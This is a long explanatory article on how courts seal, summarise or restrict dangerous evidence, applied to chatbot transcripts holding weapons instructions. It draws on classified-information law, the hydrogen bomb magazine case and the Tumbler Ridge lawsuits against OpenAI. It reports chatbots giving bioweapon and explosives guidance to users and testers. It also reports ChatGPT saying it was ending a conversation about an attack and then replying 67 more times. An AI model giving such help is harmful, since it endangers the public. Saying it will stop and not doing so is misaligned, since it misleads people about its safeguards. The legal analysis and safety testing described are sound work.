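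Ellis allowed limited use of the method, for 4 minutes and 6 seconds of recordings, after an eleven-day sealed hearing, according to his second *United States v. Rosen* opinion (2007). *AIPAC Court Adopts Silent Witness Rule* (Aftergood, 2007) reported that prosecutors had asked for 18 minutes and 24 seconds, plus 36 documents. Ellis also ordered some substitutions that the government opposed, and the Fourth Circuit upheld them in 2009.

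Prosecutors dropped the case that year. Secrecy was only one of their problems. Ellis also required them to prove that the defendants intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Aftergood, who followed the case for the Federation of American Scientists, called the prosecutors' position "all but impossible", according to The Forward's *Prosecutors Lose Key Rulings in AIPAC Case*.

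Courts are even stricter about evidence that the jury sees but the defendant does not. In *United States v. Abu Ali*, jurors received a full document while the defendant got only an edited copy. The Fourth Circuit ruled in 2008 that this violated his right to confront the evidence against him, but it upheld his conviction because it found the error harmless.

### Can a judge stand in for the defence?

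A defendant can object that section 4 lets the government word evidence that may hurt its own case, and defend that wording to a judge in private. Even a fair judge may miss the importance of a detail, because the defence knows its own case better. In the invented case, the chatbot's description of a part might match the bomber's plans exactly, but a judge who knew little about scanners could cut it as a technicality.

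Courts say that judges must read the evidence as a defence lawyer would. In 2012 the Sixth Circuit described its job in such cases as acting like "standby counsel for the defendants". Judges have also found ways to make up for what the defence cannot see. In the prosecution of Lewis Libby, Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff, the judge let the defence explain privately what it needed, so that he could assess the government's secret evidence with that in mind. In the case about the alleged Israeli torture, a judge heard some evidence without the defence present and drew inferences from it against the government.

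Libby's arrangement is the most useful of these because it lets the defence tell the judge what to look for without revealing its strategy to prosecutors. The defence lawyers still have to guess what an unseen document might contain. A judge reviewing AI evidence could reduce the guesswork by giving them harmless facts about the missing passage, such as its length, when it was written, and which version of the model produced it.

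### Why most AI cases fall outside the Act

The Act applies only in federal criminal cases, and only to classified information and certain nuclear information that is secret by law from its creation. Most dangerous chatbot transcripts will not qualify, because they are in a private company's logs and no official has classified them. This is why the invented transcript came from a military laboratory.

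Only the executive branch can classify a transcript, and judges cannot overrule a classification they think is excessive. An official could classify a harmless but embarrassing passage, and the judge would have to work with a summary of it. But the judge would still decide whether the summary was fair to the defendant, and would need evidence of real harm before closing the courtroom.

Courts have some power to order substitutions outside the Act. In 2011 a federal judge in Maryland let the government use them for unclassified information in *United States v. Drake*, the prosecution of a former National Security Agency employee. The judge relied on a separate law that protects information about the agency's activities. An AI company would have to find comparable legal protection for its transcripts, and showing that a passage is dangerous may not be enough.

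### The state secrets privilege in civil suits

If the victims of the bombing sue the company that built the laboratory's chatbot, the Act does not apply, even though paragraph 7 is still classified. The government can instead invoke the *state secrets privilege*, a judge-made rule that lets it withhold information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to endanger national security.

Only the government can claim the privilege, so the company could not use it to hide an embarrassing log. The head of the responsible department must review the matter personally and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether the claim is valid, sometimes without reading the evidence. A valid claim protects the evidence absolutely, however much the victims need it.

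The Supreme Court set out the modern rule on state secrets in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. Three civilian observers had died when a bomber testing secret equipment crashed, and their widows wanted the Air Force's accident report. The Court let the government withhold the report and did not read it first. The widows could continue their case because the government had offered to let them question the surviving crew members, an offer the Court thought they should have accepted.

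Other plaintiffs have had no substitute for the secret evidence. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, a suit over the alleged secret transfer of prisoners, because it saw no way to try the case without exposing state secrets. Large companies can lose out too. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to resolve part of a dispute between the government and its contractors over a failed stealth aircraft. The government wanted $1.35 billion back and the contractors wanted $1.2 billion more, but the Court left both sides where they were.

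The victims could therefore lose their suit if they needed paragraph 7 to prove their case or if the company needed it to defend itself. In the criminal case, a one-sentence admission might have been enough.

A government that prosecutes someone has a strong reason to write a fair summary of classified evidence, because it can keep its secrets, in the Supreme Court's words, "only at the price of letting the defendant go free". It lacks that reason in a civil suit between private parties, where it loses nothing if the case collapses.

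Judges in civil cases use procedures similar to the Act's, according to Reagan, and the government sometimes offers a substitute, as it did with the bomber's crew. But no uniform rules require either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) suggests that Congress may want to consider a similar law for civil cases. Copying the Act's text would not be enough, because a judge cannot punish the government by dismissing a case that somebody else brought. Congress would have to require the government to propose a summary whenever possible and let the judge reject a bad one.

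## Protecting weapons-related text that no government has classified

A chatbot's instructions for growing a pathogen or building an explosive are usually neither classified nor illegal to possess. Federal law punishes people who teach bomb-making for use in a violent crime, but this does not apply to a lawyer who reads a transcript to prepare a case. A judge can still keep such text from the public, as the redactions in the Tumbler Ridge cases show, and can use a protective order to limit who reads it. But no statute specifies when the judge should do this, whom to vet, or what to show the jury instead.

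### Nuclear information that is born secret

Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects a category of information called *Restricted Data*. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the plutonium or enriched uranium they need, and on using those materials to generate energy. Unless the government has declassified it, this information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Passing it on is a crime for anyone who intends to injure the United States, or has reason to believe someone will use it to do so or to help a foreign country. The government can also ask a court to forbid publication.

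The Energy Department has applied the law to private work at least twice, according to Secrecy News. Both cases involved enriching uranium with lasers.

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that the Act may well apply to AI. If a chatbot explained how to build a nuclear bomb, its answer could be Restricted Data even if the model had pieced it together from public sources. The weights of an openly available model might also be born secret if people could retrieve the information from them. For a closed model, whose developer can filter its answers, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. The argument about outputs follows closely from the Act's wording, but the one about weights is more speculative, partly because it is hard to say which of a model's billions of numbers hold a particular secret.

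If Zhang and Henderson are right, an auditor without a clearance who persuades a model to design a nuclear bomb may then hold a secret document. In a federal criminal case, the court would have rules for handling that document, because the 1980 Act's substitution procedures cover Restricted Data. But biology, chemistry and conventional explosives have no born-secret category.

### The hydrogen bomb article

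In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, was preparing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had taken five undergraduate science courses and had never held a security clearance. He had worked from interviews, visits to weapons plants and public documents. The magazine sent the Energy Department a copy and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued.

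Judge Robert Warren heard *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. He relied on written statements from experts and officials, and read the most sensitive ones in camera. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances and could read them too, but could not discuss them with their clients. Morland and the editors declined clearances, which would have required them to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. Morland therefore never heard the government's full explanation of what was dangerous in his article.

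The experts disagreed. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that the design in the article did not appear in the public literature. Theodore Postol, who worked at a government laboratory, said any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia entry. Warren held no hearing at which lawyers could cross-examine the experts. He also rejected a suggestion to appoint his own panel, because it would "merely proliferate the opinions of experts" on both sides.

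Warren offered mediation instead. A lawyer or retired judge would lead a panel of two senior weapons scientists and two people from the media, all with clearances. The panel would meet the parties and report within ten days on which passages to delete. The parties did not agree, and on March 26 Warren barred the magazine from publishing the technical passages.

Warren conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He banned it mainly because a court could later correct a wrongful ban, while wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He added that the danger would have justified the ban even without the Atomic Energy Act. A judge who wanted to restrict instructions for making a pathogen could cite that statement, but it is weak support because no appeals court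 ever ruled on Warren's decision, and his reasoning could justify banning almost anything if the feared disaster is large enough.

The ban lasted six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports in the Los Alamos library. The government said they were there because of a declassification error. Judge Warren heard arguments in a closed hearing in June, according to the U.S. District Court's *Memorandum and Order*, and refused to lift the ban. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, described his own bomb design in a letter to a senator, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter in September. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

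The ban applied to one magazine and could not stop other people from working out the same ideas. A court that seals a chatbot transcript has a similar problem if another user can later get the same answer.

The government also revealed information through the lawsuit itself. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's public statements to the court had effectively confirmed that Morland's design was correct, something nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. Courts therefore need to protect the explanation of why a text is dangerous as well as the text itself.

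### Background checks for civil litigants

Congress has already let private litigants read *Sensitive Security Information* (SSI), a kind of unclassified information about transport security that includes screening procedures and no-fly lists. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may forbid the release of SSI if it decides that disclosure would harm transport security.

After the September 11 attacks, disputes over these documents slowed lawsuits about air crashes. Kreindler, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, complained in *The Battle For Production of Aviation Security Documents* that TSA had a huge backlog of documents to review and had released only a few, heavily redacted. Some of the backlogged documents concerned a crash that, according to the firm, raised no security issues.

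In 2006 Congress gave civil litigants a way to get access to this information, in section 525(d) of a homeland security spending law. They must show that they have a substantial need for the information and cannot get an equivalent without undue hardship. The judge must issue an order protecting it. Anyone who will read it must then pass a criminal history check and a terrorism assessment like those for aviation workers. The government can still refuse access if it shows that the person's record or the sensitivity of the information would present a risk of harm to the nation.

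The check is fairly easy to complete. TSA's *Sensitive Security Information Threat Assessments* estimates that about seven litigants a year need one and that each spends 131 minutes on it, more than half of that traveling to have their fingerprints taken. The fingerprint fee is $12. Lawyers also answer questions about their professional standing, and experts and court reporters need separate approval. The estimate excludes the time applicants wait for a decision, which could matter more to a court with a trial date.

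In *Khairullah v. McHenry* (2025), the federal district court in Massachusetts applied the law in a suit over the government's terrorism watchlist. The government wanted to move the case to another court. In a memorandum that only the judge could read, it argued that at least one plaintiff had no right to sue. Judge Mastroianni refused to decide this in secret and ruled that the plaintiffs' lawyers could read the memorandum if they passed the checks and were bound by a strict attorneys'-eyes-only order.

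Mastroianni objected that the government was trying to win with evidence its opponents could not see, not just to keep a secret. An AI company should face the same objection if it defends itself with a transcript it refuses to show the plaintiff.

Litigants can take some disputes over SSI, but not all, to a federal appeals court. Section 525(d) lets these courts review both the evidence and the terms of access, as the privacy group EPIC (2016) pointed out in a court filing. But in 2020 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that it had no jurisdiction over a challenge to TSA's power to withhold SSI in discovery.

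Instructions for growing a pathogen are not SSI, but a judge could write safeguards like those in section 525(d) into a protective order. Without a statute, the court would probably have to use a commercial background check, which cannot search the government's terrorism databases. The judge should also keep the final power to refuse access. Section 525(d) gives that power to a government agency, but in a private lawsuit the only comparable party is the company being sued.

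### Grading the danger instead of showing the text

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 already lets judges in civil and criminal cases appoint a neutral expert witness, whom both sides can cross-examine, and the parties can still call their own experts. The court's expert should not also serve as a special master appointed under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53 to screen chat logs, because someone who has decided which passages to withhold will find it hard to testify neutrally about how dangerous they are.

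The expert could read the transcript and tell the jury how accurate the instructions were and how much they added to what the user could have found anyway. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, published a similar judgment about a chatbot's answers on viruses. It redacted the sensitive passages and reported that the answers broadly matched public science. The answers were accurate enough to be meaningful to a trained person with a suitable laboratory, though they were not complete protocols.

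Suppose a pharmacy student poisons several people after consulting a chatbot, and the victims sue its developer. The judge adopts this invented scale:

| Grade | Accuracy | Added danger compared with an ordinary internet search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An attempt would fail | None |
| 1 | Mostly right, but an essential step is wrong or missing | Saves the user hours |
| 2 | Right except for errors that a trained person could fix | Saves the user weeks |
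| 3 | Right throughout | Supplies something the user could not have found |

Both sides' experts grade the transcript 2 for accuracy. The victims' expert grades it 3 for added danger, and the company's expert grades it 0. The neutral expert asks each of them to identify, in a sealed document, the passages that led to their grade, rather than averaging the two to 1.5, a grade neither expert agrees with.

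Both experts point to passage 9. The company's expert has found the same fact in an old textbook. The victims' expert replies that the book mentions it in passing and gives readers no reason to think it important. The victims' expert also pictured the user as a professional chemist, while the company's expert pictured a beginner with no equipment, who could not have used the advice.

The judge tells both experts to grade the transcript for a third-year pharmacy student who had the equipment the police found. The victims' expert lowers the grade to 2 because the fact was in print, and the company's expert raises it to 1 because the student could have used the fact. They now disagree only about whether the chatbot saved him hours or weeks. The jury can decide that from his coursework, his search history and testimony about how hard the textbook was to find, without reading passage 9.

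Warren feared that neutral experts would just add more opinions. In this example, the neutral expert mainly helps by finding out what the other two experts disagree about.

Experts disagree about real transcripts in much the same way. In April 2026 *The New York Times* reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations about biological weapons (reprinted in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). Google said its biologists had found that the Gemini conversations contained only public, harmless information. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought that some of the logistical advice could help skilled biologists plan an attack. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could make a virus, but worried about experienced people using AI. Kuhn's and Palacios's judgments depend on the user's skill, so a grade means little unless it specifies the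 user.

A graded finding works best when both sides agree to it, because the rules of evidence normally require the original document to prove its contents. If they don't agree, an expert may still give an opinion without first describing the facts behind it, but the other side can ask about those facts in cross-examination. The judge would then have to limit the questions or close the courtroom for part of the testimony. Either way, jurors should read the harmless parts of the transcript in full, including any warnings, refusals or encouragement, because those may show whether the company was careless.

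Publishing the accuracy grade can be dangerous. If the student had posted his transcript online, a public finding that it was right throughout would confirm to every reader that the method works, much as the government's statements did for Morland's design. The judge could seal the grade and announce only whether the chatbot gave the student material help.

Courts may also struggle to find a neutral expert, because AI companies hire from a small group of specialists to test their models for catastrophic risks. Kevin Esvelt, a geneticist at MIT who gave the *Times* some of the transcripts, has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. A judge should at least require candidates to disclose any work for AI companies.

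### How testers limit the spread of their own material

Testing models for biological risks produces the same kind of text that courts need to contain. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested a chatbot for its developer before release. The chatbot described how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to spread it. Relman told the *Times* about the conversation, but asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen or publish other details that might inspire an attack. He would not name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. Esvelt shared some of his transcripts and withheld others that he considered too dangerous. The *Times* then showed the transcripts it had to seven outside experts.

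These precautions depended on private contracts and individual judgment. Relman's agreement also kept the public from learning which company had made the chatbot, although he thought the safeguards the company added after his test were insufficient. A court could probably compel him to testify despite the agreement, but the victims of an attack would first have to know that he had tested the model used in the attack.

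Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge is more formal because the government controls the secrets. A 2024 presidential memorandum called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment.

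The two organizations then built a classifier, software that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they did this without exchanging their secrets. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on invented prompts, so NNSA did not have to see users' conversations. NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

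In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. About three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful, since missing 5.2 percent of them lowered overall accuracy by only 3.8 points. Real traffic contains a far smaller share of harmful conversations. FedScoop reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent could still raise no false alarms on 80 prompts.

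False alarms appeared in real use when events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. Anthropic found that a second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled these conversations as harmless.

A special master could use a similar classifier to search chat logs before one side hands them to the other. If 20 million conversations included 20,000 harmless ones on nuclear topics, a 4 percent false-alarm rate would flag 800 of those for a person to read, which is manageable. But the classifier might miss one dangerous conversation in 20, or more if real users' requests are less plainly worded than the test prompts. Screening for pathogens or explosives would also require a new list of warning signs from people who know which details are dangerous.

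### Stopping companies from hiding embarrassing evidence

The main objection to all these restrictions is that whoever labels a text hazardous can use the label to hide embarrassing evidence. This has happened with SSI. The chemical company Bayer stored large quantities of the highly toxic chemical methyl isocyanate above ground at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. According to a U.S. Senate report, Bayer's chief executive testified in 2009 that the company had invoked the SSI label partly to avoid public debate about the chemical.

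Before the US government took *The Progressive* to court over Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, Morland had a congressman ask the Energy Department questions about plutonium production. The department responded by classifying the questions.

Federal transport law now states that it does not authorize using the SSI label to conceal violations of the law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition (U.S. Code, *Title 49 Transportation*). Someone has to enforce such a rule. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2014) devoted part of a report to the label's inappropriate use to block releases under the Freedom of Information Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Security Information and Transportation Security* considers other possible checks, including time limits and an oversight board. Since weapons instructions remain usable, a court could review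 the label every few years instead of setting a time limit, and lift it if the information has become common knowledge.

In a lawsuit, the best way to check what a company wants to restrict is to let the other side's expert read all of it in a secure room, after a background check. The company should label individual passages, not whole conversations, and give a reason for each label. If the expert objects, a neutral expert or the judge should decide. If the company labeled passages in bad faith, it should pay for the dispute and lose the restriction on those passages.

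An AI company also has a reason not to overuse the label. When the *Times* asked about its transcripts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. A company that says this in its defense will struggle to persuade a judge that the same text is too dangerous for the plaintiff's expert to read.

It would be safer for a judge to let companies label passages provisionally than to treat the label as an admission that the chatbot gave dangerous help. Treating it as an admission would discourage honest labels as well as false ones, and a company might hand over a working recipe without restrictions to avoid conceding anything. The judge would then require companies that used provisional labels to take a position on the danger before trial.

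These measures only help if someone outside the company knows the transcript exists. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to. The duty to report and preserve CSAM has no equivalent for weapons instructions. A judge who expects a dispute over such transcripts should therefore order the company to preserve them before anyone argues about who may read them.

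## Deciding what goes on the public record

Background checks and secure rooms limit which lawyers and experts read a dangerous transcript. The public is harder to exclude, because American courts presume that anyone may read what the parties file. Sealing a filing can hide part of the basis for a judge's decision, but putting a weapons recipe on a public docket makes it available to anyone with an internet connection.

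### Good cause and compelling reasons

The leading case on sealing in California's federal courts is *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2006. Kenneth Kamakana, a police detective, alleged that his department had punished him for reporting misconduct by other officers. The *Honolulu Advertiser* asked the court to unseal documents in the case, and the federal government objected. A magistrate judge reviewed the documents and released most of them, but allowed redactions of details such as officers' home addresses and Social Security numbers. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision.

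The standard for keeping a document off the public record depends on how the parties use it. Good cause is enough for a protective order in discovery and for sealing evidence attached to a minor procedural motion. Sealing a document filed with a motion that could decide the case requires "compelling reasons" backed by specific facts. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit extended this stricter test to any motion "more than tangentially related to the merits".

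A chat log can therefore fall under first one standard and then the other. The 20 million conversations in the newspapers' copyright case were only for the opposing lawyers, under a protective order. If the newspapers quoted one of them in a motion for judgment, OpenAI would need compelling reasons to keep the quotation sealed. Having marked the conversation confidential would not help OpenAI much. In *Kamakana*, the government said it had relied on a protective order, and the court answered that the judge who approved the order had made no findings about the particular documents.

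The Ninth Circuit also held that embarrassment, or the threat of more lawsuits, does not by itself justify sealing. In *Trulove v. D'Amico et al*, the federal district court for the Northern District of California said a judge should weigh the public's interest in understanding the judicial process and the risk that someone will use the material for scandal or libel or to infringe trade secrets. The court did not list physical danger, but *Kamakana* treats such misuses as examples, so a judge can reasonably add bomb-making.

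### The Tumbler Ridge logs

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to seal all of the killer's ChatGPT conversations, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3. The Canadian Press reported that the judge found a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published many of the messages.

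| Reason for secrecy | Who raised it | Corley's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian police investigation | OpenAI | Rejected: the police had not asked for sealing |
| British Columbia privacy law | OpenAI | Rejected: the reference was too vague, and nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest |
| Stored Communications Act | OpenAI | Rejected: OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |
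| Possible sexual content involving a minor | Plaintiffs | Rejected: the content is central to the claims |
| Guidance on making explosives and other weapons | Plaintiffs | Accepted |

She also let the parties withhold some names for safety reasons, according to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* by the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026).

OpenAI's first two arguments relied on the interests of others, who did not support it. The police took no position. The province opposed sealing, and no one in British Columbia had objected on privacy grounds, though the motions had been pending for more than a month. Kyla Lee adds that the province's privacy commissioner is reportedly seeking the logs too. The party asking for secrecy has to prove the harm, and OpenAI had no statement from the police. Their silence doesn't prove that disclosure is harmless, since a foreign police force may not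 follow every motion in a California court.

The Stored Communications Act argument was harder to resolve. This 1986 law restricts when companies that carry or store people's electronic messages may disclose them. It fits email, where the company passes a message from one person to another. But a chatbot's user writes to the company's own software, so the company may count as the recipient, and the Act lets recipients disclose what they receive. Corley decided only that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied, so another AI company could still make a fuller argument that it does.

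The plaintiffs wanted the logs public but themselves asked the judge to withhold the weapons guidance, which gave Corley a narrow alternative to OpenAI's request. In another case, the plaintiffs might want maximum publicity while the company insists that its chatbot revealed nothing dangerous. Neither side would have a reason to propose redactions, so the judge would have to notice the danger without their help.

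### Why she redacted weapons guidance but not sexual content

The plaintiffs also wanted the sexual content kept out of public view. Corley disagreed because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including its alleged responses to requests for violent sexualized fantasies. Without those exchanges, the public could not understand what the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of. Publishing text also does not create the possession problem that an image would.

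A court cannot decide what to publish only by asking whether a passage is central to the case, because ChatGPT's alleged help with weapons is central too. A disturbing fantasy shows how the chatbot behaved, but working instructions also help the reader build something. A short description, such as "ChatGPT explained how to repair the gun", can usually replace the instructions without hiding the accusation. A chatbot's tone, or its willingness to play along, is harder to describe without quoting the chatbot.

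Publishing a killer's conversations may inspire imitators, even when the conversations contain no instructions. In 2006 a Colorado sheriff refused to release the Columbine High School killers' home videos for that reason. The next year, a federal judge sealed the depositions of the killers' parents for 20 years. The parties had taken those depositions in discovery and then settled, so the public's claim to them was weaker than its claim to filed complaints and briefs. A party worried about imitation in the Tumbler Ridge cases would need evidence about particular passages, such as an expert's opinion that they glorify the attack, because general concern about violent content would justify sealing almost the whole log.

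### What the public learned on December 8

The court unsealed the first documents on December 8. *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026) describes a 90-page complaint by Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed in the shooting. The complaint is one of 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman over the shooting, and no court has yet tested his allegations.

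According to the complaint, the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT moved from violent stories in December 2024 to real places by May 2025. When the shooter brought up an attack on a shopping mall, ChatGPT at first refused and said it was ending the conversation, but it then produced 67 more replies in the same thread. Publishing that count shows the public that the safeguard did not end the conversation, without helping anyone carry out an attack.

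OpenAI objects that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Readers cannot judge those figures from excerpts, because they would need to know how many requests ChatGPT answered and what happened after each refusal. OpenAI's objection is therefore a good argument for releasing more of the log, although the company asked for the opposite.

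OpenAI also argues that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Corley can hardly assess that comparison without considering what ChatGPT wrote. The logs may therefore help decide the case, which strengthens the public's claim to see them.

How much of the complete logs will become public is still unsettled. The Canadian Press reports that the parties have 14 days to meet about a "narrowly tailored proposal" for filing the weapons conversations under seal. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, instead reports that they have seven days to discuss redactions to the complete logs and 14 days to file motions defending each item they want sealed. On either account, the 14 days end on December 17.

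### Working through a log passage by passage

Corley's approach requires someone to identify each dangerous passage and justify withholding it. Other California judges work similarly. In *Dunsmore v. State of California* (2025), the federal court for the Southern District of California accepted medical privacy as a compelling reason but allowed redactions only where needed. In the Northern District, Judge Jon Tigar's *Standing Order Governing Administrative Motions to File Materials Under Seal* (2026) reminds lawyers to file separate motions when different parties must justify different parts of a document. That rule would suit a chat log in which the company wants to protect a system design and the plaintiffs want to withhold a recipe.

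The parties' agreement is not enough to seal a court record. In May 2026, a Northern District judge ordered the plaintiffs to justify sealing a child's settlement even though nobody had opposed the request (*Order to Show Cause re Sealing*, 2026).

For a weapons transcript, the parties could give the judge a sealed copy with each proposed redaction numbered. A public list would include each passage's length and general subject, who wants it withheld, and why. One entry might read: "Message 212, 90 words, assembly of a device, withheld at the plaintiffs' request because an expert considers it usable." Readers would learn that ChatGPT had discussed assembling a device, but not how to do it.

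The judge should also check whether a passage is already public, since sealing a widely published message protects nobody. But one leaked message does not make the rest of the conversation public. Newspapers may have paraphrased a technical detail, or printed it without knowing whether it was genuine. An official copy would confirm it, just as the government's court filings in the hydrogen bomb case confirmed Howard Morland's design. If judges gave too much weight to earlier publication, a litigant could defeat a sealing request by leaking the document first. The judge should therefore compare the passage's exact words with what has been published and ask what the official version would add.

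### When harmless passages add up

Reviewing passages one at a time can miss a danger that comes from combining them. Suppose a court blacks out the quantity in message 14 to hide how much of ingredient B goes into a mixture. In message 9, the user mentions buying a 1,000-gram bag of B. In message 22, the chatbot says 400 grams of B will be left over. In message 30, the chatbot says the mixture needs half as much A as B.

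None of the three remaining messages contains a recipe, and a reviewer could reasonably release each of them. But a reader who has all three can work out that the mixture takes 600 grams of B and 300 grams of A, which includes both the redacted number and a second one that appears nowhere in the log.

Checking every combination of messages is impractical. A log with *n* messages has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ChatGPT's 1,800 refusals alone would make more than 1.6 million, and checking pairs would still miss the example above, which needs three messages. Starting from the facts that must stay secret is easier. An expert lists the quantities, materials and steps that make the instructions work, then searches the whole log for anything that reveals each one. A second expert, who has not seen the original, then tries to reconstruct the missing facts from the redacted version and public sources.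 If they succeed, the court needs to redact more.

The 41 lawsuits could also reveal dangerous information in combination. One plaintiff might quote message 9 and another message 22, even though each complaint looks safe alone. The court could prevent this by approving one redacted master copy and requiring lawyers in every case to quote only from it.

Governments have long argued that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument and let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions. The argument is sound, but a company could use it to seal anything, since nobody can prove that a sentence will never be useful when combined with another. A judge should require the company to show, in a sealed filing, which passages combine and what a reader would learn from them. The ingredient example is specific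 enough to pass that test, unlike a general warning about "pieces of a puzzle".

### Who argues for the public

Both sides in a lawsuit may accept secrecy, for example to settle quietly, so courts let outsiders *intervene*, or join a case for a limited purpose, to ask for access. In *Order Granting Motion to Intervene and Unseal Corporate Disclosure Statement* (2024), the Northern District of California let the journalist Jacob Silverman intervene and obtain a sealed filing by X Holdings, the parent company of Twitter. The Central District of California also let an outsider intervene in *Hugo Gonzalez, et al. v. The Geo Group, Inc., et al* (2026) and granted only part of the defendant's request to seal.

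A Georgia lawsuit against OpenAI shows how easily court records can stay secret when nobody asks for them. The state court sealed part of the record in November 2024. A legal clinic at New York University asked the judge to unseal it, and neither side objected at the hearing five months later, in April 2025. The judge found that no one had shown that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest, according to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025).

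Journalists who challenge the sealing of a weapons transcript must argue about words they cannot read. A public list of redactions would help them choose which ones to contest. The judge could also let the journalists' expert read the disputed passages under the same restrictions as the parties' experts. The expert could then tell the judge that a passage is common knowledge, but could not tell the journalists what it contains.

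Reporters can hold a company to account without publishing dangerous instructions. They need the dates, the warnings and refusals, the chatbot's encouragement, and any sign that staff knew about the danger, but they seldom need technical details such as quantities. When a redaction removes more than technical details, the judge should suspect that it protects the company's reputation.

### How redactions fail

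A correct ruling on what to keep secret doesn't protect the material if lawyers redact it badly. In January 2019 lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a document with black boxes over several passages. The text was still underneath, and reporters could copy and paste it into another document. The hidden text showed that prosecutors had accused Manafort of lying about sharing polling data with an associate whom the FBI linked to Russian intelligence.

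Covering text with a black rectangle without deleting it was already a common mistake in 2011. That year Timothy Lee, then a researcher at Princeton, used software to search 1.8 million federal court documents for redactions drawn as black rectangles. He found them in about 2,000 documents, and in 194 of those the hidden text was still readable. His sample did not include documents in which the text had been deleted properly, so the failure rate for all redactions was lower than the roughly 10% he found.

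Corley saw redactions fail in a case she heard in 2023, the Federal Trade Commission's challenge to Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Someone had blacked out figures in a Sony document with a marker pen, but the scanned copy still showed what two PlayStation games had cost to make. A few months later, Microsoft sent the court a set of exhibits to publish that still contained confidential plans for future Xbox consoles, and the plans also ended up online.

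The unredacted parts of a document can sometimes reveal what was redacted. In 2020, a court released a deposition of Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It redacted names in the text but left in an alphabetical index of the words, with gaps where the names had been. Journalists at *Slate* worked out several names from the position of those gaps. An index to a weapons transcript could reveal the name of a redacted chemical in the same way.

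The width of a black redaction box can help a reader guess the short word or number under it. The safest method is to delete the secret text, put a marker of standard length in its place, and create a new file without the original's index, attachments or hidden data. Before the lawyers submit this copy, someone who did not prepare it should try to recover the deleted text.

### How sealed filings leak from the court

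Federal courts store most filings in an electronic system called CM/ECF, and the public reads the open ones through a website called PACER. Sealed documents have normally gone into CM/ECF too, with settings that stop the public from opening them, so a hacker who got past those settings could read them.

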